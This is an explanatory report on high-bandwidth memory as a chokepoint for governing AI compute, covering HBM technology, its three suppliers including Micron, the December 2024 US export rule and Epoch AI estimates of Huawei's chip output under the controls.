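# High-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint for governing AI compute, and the role of Micron Technology

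## What high-bandwidth memory is and why only three firms supply it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as a vertical stack of dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) and placed right beside a processor, so that it can send the processor far more data each second than ordinary memory can. The dies are DRAM, the standard working memory of phones, laptops and servers. South Korea's SK hynix, working with the American chip designer AMD, produced the first HBM in 2013. It reached the market in 2015 in an AMD graphics chip for video games, and Nvidia brought it to data centers a year later. Every major AI chip maker now uses HBM, including China's Huawei, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

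Only three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, make HBM at a globally competitive scale, and they do so in a handful of facilities in East Asia (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, *High Bandwidth Memory*, RAND, 2026). This concentration has drawn the attention of people who work on compute governance, the effort to steer AI development through the chips and computing power it needs. In December 2024, the US government restricted sales of HBM to China. Whether controlling the supply of HBM is a good way to influence AI development depends first on how much performance an AI chip loses without it and how hard it is for a new company to make.

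### How an AI chip is put together

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or two large logic dies do the arithmetic, and HBM stacks sit along their edges. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has five stacks, and its newer chips have eight. A base die at the bottom of each stack handles the traffic between the memory and the processor. Tiny metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias run vertically through the DRAM dies above it and carry data and power.

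HBM gets its speed from having many connections rather than especially fast signals on each wire. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that more than a thousand wires link one stack to the logic die, and that an ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring that dense. Chipmakers therefore mount the stacks and the logic die side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the fine wiring between them. This step is called advanced packaging. The memory and the logic die come from separate factories, often in separate countries, and are first brought together at this step.

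The stacks have to sit close to the logic die because moving data farther takes more energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites figures of roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. But a logic die has only four edges, and designers usually use two of them for communication with other chips. That leaves little room beside the die, so designers who want more memory have to make the stacks taller.

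Ma and Patterson (2026) give a rough comparison with ordinary server memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. A 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack moves about 1,638 gigabytes a second and draws 40 watts, while a 64-gigabyte module of standard DDR5 memory moves 51 gigabytes a second and draws 12 watts. The stack therefore has about 32 times the bandwidth and about ten times the bandwidth per watt. It is also much more expensive. The vias take up space that could have held data. SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, compared with 0.296 for one of its DDR4 dies, according to Patel and colleagues. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* estimates that HBM accounts for around half the manufacturing cost of an H100 and 60% or more for the later Blackwell generation.

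### The memory wall

Chip designers pay this much because of a problem older than modern AI. *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note by Wulf and McKee (1995), gave the problem its name. Processor speeds were improving much faster than memory speeds, so computers would eventually spend most of their time waiting for data.

Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory size and bandwidth in AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center chips going back to the mid-2000s. Arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 127 and bandwidth by about eight. The gap grew even though HBM sharply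 increased both memory size and bandwidth after Nvidia adopted it in 2016.

Engineers use the roofline model to work out when the wall matters. It sets a ceiling on the speed of any program:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations the program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. If the number is low, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed and part of the logic die sits idle. Faster memory would not help a program with a high number, because the arithmetic units limit its speed.

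The standard H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to do at least roughly 295 operations for every byte it fetches for the chip to reach full speed. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives a lower threshold of 214 for the H100 NVL, a variant with somewhat less computing power and somewhat more memory bandwidth.

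### Which AI work is short of bandwidth

Generating text falls far below the threshold. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight the model uses. Weights are the numbers that make up the model. For a single user at 16-bit precision, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. By the formula, the H100 can then do at most 3.35 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of its peak.

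The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 occupies 16 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it to generate each token for a lone user. An H100 takes just under five milliseconds to do this, which limits that user to about 210 tokens a second. Doubling the memory's speed would double this limit, whereas a logic die twice as powerful would not raise it.

Operators get around some of this by batching, or serving many users at once so that each weight is fetched once and used for all of them. A batch of a few hundred users brings the handling of the weights near the threshold. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, and the chip must reread it for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce this rereading, Patel and Singh observe, because no two users share a cache. The caches also get big. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 needs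 140 gigabytes for its weights and about 43 for the cache of one 128,000-token conversation, so four such caches take up more memory than the model itself.

Slow memory reduces a chip's performance less when it trains a model in large batches or reads a user's prompt. In both cases the chip processes many tokens in parallel and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic is more often the limit.

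Training needs a lot of memory because HBM has to hold the model's weights, the intermediate results of each layer, a gradient for every weight (the direction in which to adjust it), and the running statistics of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the adjustments. Adam, a common optimizer, tracks two statistics per weight, so with the weight itself and its gradient there are four numbers to store. Even at 16 bits each, these numbers take up 560 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. That would fill seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the intermediate results.

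Training also now involves more text generation. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve reasoning, a model generates many attempted answers, and often a second model grades them. Patel and colleagues argue that much of what used to be ordinary training is therefore coming to resemble text generation, with the same need for bandwidth. How far this holds depends on the setup. A lab that generates thousands of answers at once can batch them, though long chains of reasoning require large caches.

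Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling very large chips with SRAM, a memory that sits on the logic die and is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. Language models grew too large for it, so both firms later had to add external DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson.

### Why so few firms can make it

A company that wants to make HBM must first be good at making DRAM, a business that already has few competitors. It must then buy more machines to etch the vias, fill them by plating, and thin the wafers, which need temporary carriers to survive handling. Most of the wafers also need metal contact bumps on both faces instead of one. The company then has to stack the chips, and small failure rates compound as it does so.

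A difference of four percentage points in the success rate per die might be tolerable in ordinary memory, but it can be ruinous in high-bandwidth memory, where one bad die can spoil a whole stack. If each die in a stack of 12 has a 99% chance of being sound and bonding properly, the stack has about an 89% chance of working (0.99^12). At 95% per die, the chance is only 54%. To get 100 good stacks, a manufacturer must build about 113 at the higher rate and 185 at the lower one, and each failed stack can waste eleven good dies along with the bad one. With 16 dies per stack, the chance of a working stack falls to 85% at the higher rate and 44% at the lower one.

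Actual yields are probably lower than this arithmetic suggests. Patel and colleagues, who use a similar rule, warn that defects too small to matter in one layer can add up, so that a slight tilt repeated over several dies can spoil the stack. They also think that makers lose more in producing the dies than in stacking them, largely because the vias have to carry enough power to the top. All three suppliers get much lower yields than they do in conventional memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that high prices more than made up for this at SK hynix and Micron, but that Samsung was doing worse.

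Heat is another difficulty, because DRAM tolerates it badly and the inner dies of a stack cannot easily shed it. Memory failures are the leading cause of breakdowns in data center GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. SK hynix fills the gaps between its dies with a molded compound that conducts heat better than the film Samsung and Micron use. It developed the compound with a supplier, so competitors cannot simply buy the formula.

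Nor does the target stay still. Ma and Patterson list the highest specifications of each generation:

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest stack (GiB) | Nvidia chip (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 (5) |
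| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | R100 (8) |

With HBM4, manufacturers also switched the base die from a memory process to a logic process, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes. An HBM4 supplier therefore needs access to a logic factory as well as a memory factory. By the time a firm masters a generation several years late, chip designers elsewhere have already moved to a newer one.

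Customers, above all Nvidia, test each supplier's finished stacks before accepting them, and this can delay even the market leader, SK hynix. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce reported that SK hynix had trouble with the timing of data signals in its HBM4. According to the Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, customer approval was delayed, volume production moved to the third quarter, and SK hynix shifted some capacity to ordinary DRAM. Samsung had begun shipping its own HBM4 in February.

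The capital cost discourages other firms from entering. Samsung and SK hynix are spending heavily on new memory plants, and SK hynix filed in June 2026 to list shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to TechInsights' *AI Memory Investment, Apple Price Increases, IBM 0.7nm and Physical AI* (2026). Costs fall for most memory as the technology matures, but HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, by Ma and Patterson's figures, because taller stacks are harder to make.

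### Who makes it, and where

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the following shares of the HBM market, which add up to slightly more than 100% in the latest quarter because of rounding:

| Firm | Headquarters | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Main HBM sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 64% | 50% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea |
| Samsung | South Korea | 15% | 33% | Pyeongtaek and South Chungcheong, South Korea |
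| Micron | United States | 21% | 18% | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan |

Samsung may now lead the HBM market for the first time in the current boom. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix $7.6 billion, 권 reports. Even if the order has changed, the top three suppliers are still the same. Counterpoint Research gives CXMT, China's largest memory maker, 10% of the whole DRAM market, which includes HBM, but CXMT sells too little HBM to appear in the table. AI Frontiers estimates that it trails the leaders by three to four years.

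Micron came to HBM late. According to *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix*, one of its senior engineers dismissed the technology at a 2016 industry conference in favor of Micron's own rival design, the Hybrid Memory Cube. Micron later skipped standard HBM3 and went straight to its successor, HBM3E. Patel and colleagues credit this surprising leap to Micron's work on the vias and on power delivery. So catching up is possible, at least for a company that is already one of the world's top DRAM makers and can buy any tool it wants.

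Micron, headquartered in Boise, Idaho, is the only one of the three suppliers based in the United States, but it makes its HBM in Asia. It fabricates the memory dies in Japan and packages the stacks in Taiwan. The US government has direct jurisdiction over one HBM supplier, Micron, which has less than a fifth of the market. To affect the other two, the US government needs South Korea's cooperation or legal reach over Korean firms.

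## How control of memory is meant to limit AI computing power

Algorithms, datasets and trained models are hard for a government to restrict because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost and send them abroad. Computing power is easier to restrict because it comes from machines that somebody has to build, ship and plug in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first full case for governing AI through its hardware, based on four properties of computing power.

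Large-scale computing is detectable, because training a leading model can take thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, so a government does not have to police thousands of manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. They also warn that such policies could expose commercial secrets, concentrate power, and miss dangerous models that need little computing power.

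Their summary gives chip design, chip fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns, as examples of concentrated steps. HBM fits some parts of the argument better than others. Three firms make nearly all of it, and they can refuse to sell it and easily count the stacks that leave their factories. The stacks are harder to detect afterward, because each is smaller than a postage stamp and uses no power until someone installs it, whereas a large data center shows up in power records. A control on memory therefore has to work mainly at the point of sale.

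### From stacks to finished chips

A government can target the memory separately because chipmakers add it only at the packaging step, as Grunewald and Akula point out in their AI Frontiers article on HBM. A country that designs its own AI chips and has plenty of logic dies still cannot finish the chips to the usual design without HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* tracks logic wafers, HBM and packaging as three separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can limit the supply of AI computing power.

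When memory is the scarcest input, a simple formula gives the number of chips a manufacturer can finish:

finished chips = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

The packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Suppose a manufacturer has one million memory stacks, puts eight on each chip and has a yield of 70%. It can assemble 125,000 chips, of which 87,500 will work. If it has enough logic dies for 300,000 chips, the dies for the other 175,000 stay in storage until it finds more memory.

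Grunewald and Akula use the same arithmetic to estimate how many AI chips China's own HBM production could support in 2026. Starting from seven million units of memory, a 70% yield and eight stacks per chip, they get about 600,000. They call the seven million units "dies," but the calculation only works if they are finished stacks. Seven million dies, stacked eight high, would make 875,000 stacks, which at the same yield would be enough for only about 77,000 chips. Any forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on whether the starting figure refers to dies or stacks.

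The other terms in the formula can change too. Raising the yield from 70% to 90% would let one million stacks supply 112,500 chips. The designer could also put four stacks on each chip instead of eight and finish 175,000 chips at the original yield. But each chip would have half the memory and half the bandwidth, so together they could move no more data per second than before. The extra chips would help little with generating text for a few users at a time, though they could help more with large-batch training. A shortage of HBM thus limits total memory bandwidth more firmly than it limits the number of chips.

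Huawei's case shows that a chipmaker can have plenty of logic dies but too little memory. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the US congressional committee on competition with China, TSMC produced nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that diverted them to Huawei. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so three million dies would need about 12 million stacks, assuming no packaging losses. The US government could not take back the dies, but it could still try to keep Huawei from getting the memory.

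Controlling memory limits AI computing power only while memory is scarcer than the other parts. In Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, HBM is the limit in the near term, but something else becomes the limit as Chinese memory production grows through 2030.

### Who argues for controlling memory

Several Washington research groups have shaped the debate over chip controls, but some have paid more attention to memory than others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is better known for its work on chips in general. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) surveyed policy on semiconductor exports as a whole. CSET later tracked more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organizations. It found that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend 910B and make it in China, with only marginal improvements.

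The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has likewise concentrated on the chip as a whole. It published Aarne and colleagues' study of security features that manufacturers could build into AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites their estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to spread widely. Neither this work nor CSET's tracking of Chinese chips is an argument for controlling HBM in particular.

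In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, written days after the December 2024 rule, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains that the 2022 and 2023 controls restricted advanced logic chips but left Chinese firms free to buy huge volumes of HBM. Huawei designed its Ascend chips to compete with Nvidia's, but it relied on Taiwan for logic dies and packaging and on South Korea for memory. Allen writes that cutting off HBM would be "a devastating blow to the country's AI ambitions." He adds that there is little point in banning the memory while selling China the machines to make it.

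Grunewald and Akula also want tighter controls, which they link to US sales of finished chips. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing license applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, after previously presuming denial. Part of the reasoning was that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want inferior ones from Huawei. Grunewald and Akula argue that strong HBM controls support that strategy because they keep Huawei's chips scarce and less capable.

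The House Select Committee on the CCP agrees that memory is one of China's clearest weaknesses, along with advanced logic, but opposes the H200 sales. All three HBM suppliers had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply, so memory used in chips for China is unavailable to American data centers. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese firms. At six stacks per chip, that would be more than 2.4 million stacks of HBM. China would receive them legally, already attached to better logic dies than it can make in quantity.

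The main objection to these controls is that denying China a component gives it a reason to make its own. Another CSIS analysis, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, concludes that US and allied controls have clearly accelerated China's push for self-reliance but have made limited progress toward their original goals. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has warned that the controls could help competitors build a rival ecosystem.

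How much weight this objection deserves depends on what China would have done without the controls. Its leaders had already wanted an independent chip industry for decades. But CSIS cites reports that CXMT began acquiring HBM equipment in February 2024, ten months before the rule and shortly after American commentators had suggested HBM as the next target. The timing is consistent with the objection, but it also suggests that introducing new controls slowly and publicly made the problem worse.

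### Denying memory to one country, or counting it everywhere

Besides keeping HBM from China, governments could use memory to verify an international agreement that limited AI development everywhere. They would count the stacks each country received, or cap the total, to check how many AI chips that country could have.

According to Ansari, international proposals for governing computing power are still conceptual or in early negotiation. The ones Ansari describes rely on licenses, chip registries and limits on the number of operations. Sastry and colleagues also list an international registry of AI chips as an option. Counting memory could supplement such a registry, because the few HBM makers would provide a second set of records to compare with the declared number of chips.

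Inspectors might use the formula to check how many chips a country had made, but the result would depend on the yield. If a country received eight million stacks and put eight on each chip, it would have 700,000 working chips at a 70% yield and 900,000 at a 90% yield. Unless inspectors knew the yield or counted the failed packages, the country could hide up to 200,000 chips by reporting the lower yield. Inspectors would also have to account for stacks bought before the agreement began, and for chips that use LPDDR, a slower and cheaper memory, instead of HBM.

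To deny HBM to China, the US government needs control over three suppliers, none of them Chinese. But a worldwide cap would have to include Chinese manufacturers, so China would have to agree to it and let others check its factories. After years under an HBM embargo, China might see little reason to trust such an arrangement.

### What the rule of December 2024 controls

The US government has written only the denial of HBM into its export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, set out the terms in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31, which left time for stockpiling.

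BIS created a new category for HBM, 3A090.c, on its list of controlled goods. The category covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

An HBM3 stack has a bandwidth of up to 819 gigabytes a second. If it covers roughly 110 square millimeters, its bandwidth density is about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, well above the limit of 2. The exact area hardly matters, because the stack would have to cover about 410 square millimeters to bring its density down to the limit. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The category also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards if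 its bandwidth density exceeds the limit.

A company needs a license to send this memory to China, Macau or any other country in a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also needs one to supply any company headquartered in those places, wherever the delivery goes. CSIS notes that Huawei therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS presumes that it will deny applications to supply Chinese companies, but it presumes approval when the recipient in China belongs to a company from outside the group, such as an American or Korean firm with a packaging plant there.

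#### The exception for older memory

Stacks with a density below 3.3 can go to China without an individual license if the seller meets several conditions. Allen gives 3.3 as the point where the countrywide control begins, but under the text of the rule the control begins at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit for the exception.

Allen expected the exception to allow HBM2, which dates from 2016, and to exclude everything newer. Government officials confirmed to CSIS that they intended to allow HBM2 with strict checks. However, HBM2 can qualify by only a small margin. At its top speed of 307 gigabytes a second, a stack must cover more than 93 square millimeters to qualify, while slower versions qualify at smaller sizes. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted at the time that it lacked the area figures needed for this calculation.

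The conditions are meant to keep the memory out of AI chips. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a partner country such as South Korea. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks from the seller without a distributor, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging site. The finished chip generally must stay below the performance limits for AI chips.

If the packaging site does not belong to a company from the United States or a partner country, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them. A discrepancy of more than 1%, such as more than 100 stacks missing from a shipment of 10,000, is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping anything more to the parties involved. If the seller cannot explain the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it. This is a small working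 example of the kind of count that an international agreement would need, although it depends on the finished chips coming back.

#### Memory inside a finished chip

The HBM category does not cover memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. Other categories then apply, based on the computing performance of the whole chip. Nvidia could therefore continue to sell China the H20, which contained HBM3 but was designed to stay under the 2023 performance limits, while a Chinese competitor could not buy the same memory for its own chip. BIS closed one workaround by keeping a stack under control if the only logic attached to it is an interface that manages the memory.

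The distinction between separate and packaged memory makes sense if the aim is to stop China from making AI chips, since a packaged stack is hard to reuse. But it also gives smugglers a reason to attach memory loosely to a cheap processor and remove it after delivery. It also means the HBM control alone does not limit how much high-bandwidth memory China can acquire in foreign chips.

#### The machines that make HBM

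In the same rule, BIS added controls on machines that can etch holes for through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with less than 2% variation. These thresholds are meant to separate tools for advanced packaging from those for older products. The controls also cover machines that remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias.

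BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, because the old one depended on the size of the features in each die, which let a factory stack older dies into HBM and escape the restrictions on advanced production. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than a set size or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter of the stack's footprint. One of SK hynix's HBM3 dies stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, which is below the density limit, but a stack of two would exceed it and a stack of 12 would reach 1.92. A Chinese factory that makes HBM therefore faces the same restrictions on supplies as one that makes the most advanced ordinary DRAM.

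The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the rule a month later and added checks for factories that make logic chips for other companies. Here, HBM serves as a sign that a customer may be ordering an AI chip. The checks are more lenient for some chips without HBM. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to remove this exception, because a designer can leave out HBM and still build a chip that exceeds the performance limits.

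### How US law reaches Samsung and SK hynix

These restrictions would achieve little if they applied only to Micron. The US government applies them to the two Korean suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS introduced a version of the rule for advanced computing chips in 2022. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) explains that this version also covered HBM stacks made abroad once BIS added HBM to the same category of goods.

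The rule applies to products that have the necessary connection to US technology and are going to a restricted destination or customer. According to CSIS, Samsung's and SK hynix's chips all meet the first condition because they are made with American equipment. A stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and sells to Huawei in China therefore needs a US license, even if it never passes through the United States. The US government used similar reasoning in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei designed.

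The law does not require South Korea's consent. In practice, its force depends on how much the Korean companies would lose by breaking it. They need American machines, spare parts and engineers to run their factories, and they sell much of their HBM to American chip designers. Chinese companies inside China have less to lose, and Allen does not expect the US government to get them to comply, so the rule works mainly by changing what companies in allied countries do.

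Allied consent matters more for the equipment China would need to make HBM itself. BIS applied two new foreign direct product rules to chipmaking machines, one covering advanced machines bound for China and the other covering a wider range of tools for certain companies on the Entity List. That list names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods. Sixteen companies initially fell under the wider rule, including XMC, which was developing HBM for its parent, the Chinese memory maker YMTC, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

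The US government exempted 33 countries from certain equipment requirements, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have major toolmakers and their own export controls. The Japanese and Dutch governments decide on many sales from their territory. The US government gave up some direct authority in return for cooperation, and gaps in Japanese or Dutch controls can weaken American ones. The MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill, would press allies to align their controls and let the US government act alone if they did not.

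South Korea is not on the list of exempt countries. Allen's sources in the US government described the exemption as an incentive for South Korea to adopt equivalent controls on equipment. But CSIS also raises the possibility that Seoul would prefer to stay under the American rule, since China might be less likely to retaliate if South Korea had not chosen the restrictions itself.

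## What the controls have achieved and where they fall short

By late 2026, nearly two years after the HBM rule, Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough HBM to raise their output. Some were turning to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three smaller designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

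The price rises alone are weak evidence that the control works, because memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is cutting the memory planned for a future chip. The premium in unofficial channels is better evidence, because a global shortage raises prices for every buyer and does not explain why Chinese firms would pay several times more than their competitors.

### Huawei's output in 2026

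The research group Epoch AI has modeled how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's production of AI chips. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches that memory to the Ascend chips that can use it, and calculates how many chips Huawei can finish. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100.

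The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, which gives the approximate split of computing power in the last column:

| Source of memory | Ascend model | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
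| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because half the total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR. The comparison with Nvidia also leaves out software and memory bandwidth. Huawei's software is much less mature, so its chips' real performance is probably lower than these figures suggest.

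### Why memory explains less of the gap by 2028

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 that is the 120,000 H100-equivalents in the table, and Nvidia makes nearly 200 times as much. The gap is the product of two others:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
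|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2026, and no other shortages, Nvidia would have only 2.7 times as much computing power. Under the same conditions in 2028, Nvidia would have nine times as much. Chinese memory makers will have expanded by then, but Nvidia will have moved to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot match the process used to make those chips.

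Memory thus matters less over time. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will still limit the number of Ascend chips in 2028, so more memory would let Huawei make more chips, but even an unlimited supply would leave it far behind Nvidia. Controls on logic chips and the machines that make them will account for a growing part of Nvidia's lead.

The ninefold figure is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. With a terabyte, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be roughly a quarter as large, and memory would again explain most of the gap.

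The size of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei also depends on the measure used. In total memory bandwidth, which is more relevant to generating text, the gap falls from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028. Huawei looks stronger by this measure because Nvidia's bandwidth has grown more slowly than its arithmetic speed.

### Memory bought before the rule

American officials signaled for nine months that HBM controls were coming. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu used that time to buy six million stacks from Samsung, and Chinese firms bought seven million more in the month between the announcement and enforcement.

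Epoch AI starts from the same total of 13 million stacks and assumes 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 1.5 million stacks for 300,000 of its older 910B chips and 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would have been enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it assumes smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

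On the same assumptions, the month's notice let Huawei get enough of the last seven million stacks for 560,000 910Cs, equal to more than a third of the chips it is making in 2026. Grunewald and Akula want BIS to issue future controls with as little warning as possible, even if allies have not fully agreed to them.

Huawei's large stockpile of HBM has so far weakened the control's effect, but in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up the last of these chips in 2026. From 2027 it will have to rely much more on smuggling, Chinese factories and designs that need no HBM.

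### Smuggled memory

In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited the exemption for packaged memory by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple chips. SemiAnalysis concluded from the companies' return to normal revenues that this trade had stopped, according to Grunewald and Akula.

Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from the unusually high revenue of two distributors. It treats the excess revenue as sales of restricted HBM and, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, estimates 80,000 chips from newly smuggled memory in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and revenue can rise for lawful reasons. If the distributors charged three times the assumed price, the same revenue would represent memory for only about 27,000 chips.

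Smuggling HBM on a very large scale would greatly increase Huawei's output but still leave it well behind Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from just under one million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks smuggling on that scale is implausible.

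### How much HBM China can make

CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected in late October to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. About 20% to 30% of CXMT's output meets specifications, compared with around 70% at SK hynix.

Forecasts of China's HBM production in 2026 vary widely. SemiAnalysis expected about two million stacks, while Grunewald and Akula's best guess was seven million. Grunewald and Akula call these units "dies," but treat them as stacks in their calculations.

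Timing could explain most of the difference. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A quarter of seven million is 1.75 million, close to SemiAnalysis's figure. But Grunewald and Akula do not show how they reached their number, and a more optimistic assumption about yield could have produced the same difference.

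Epoch AI's own figures support the lower forecast. Its 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM carry four stacks each, or 960,000 in all. Adding the stacks lost to packaging failures and those that go to other designers would bring China's total to perhaps 1.5 million.

Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* likewise describes production in small quantities.

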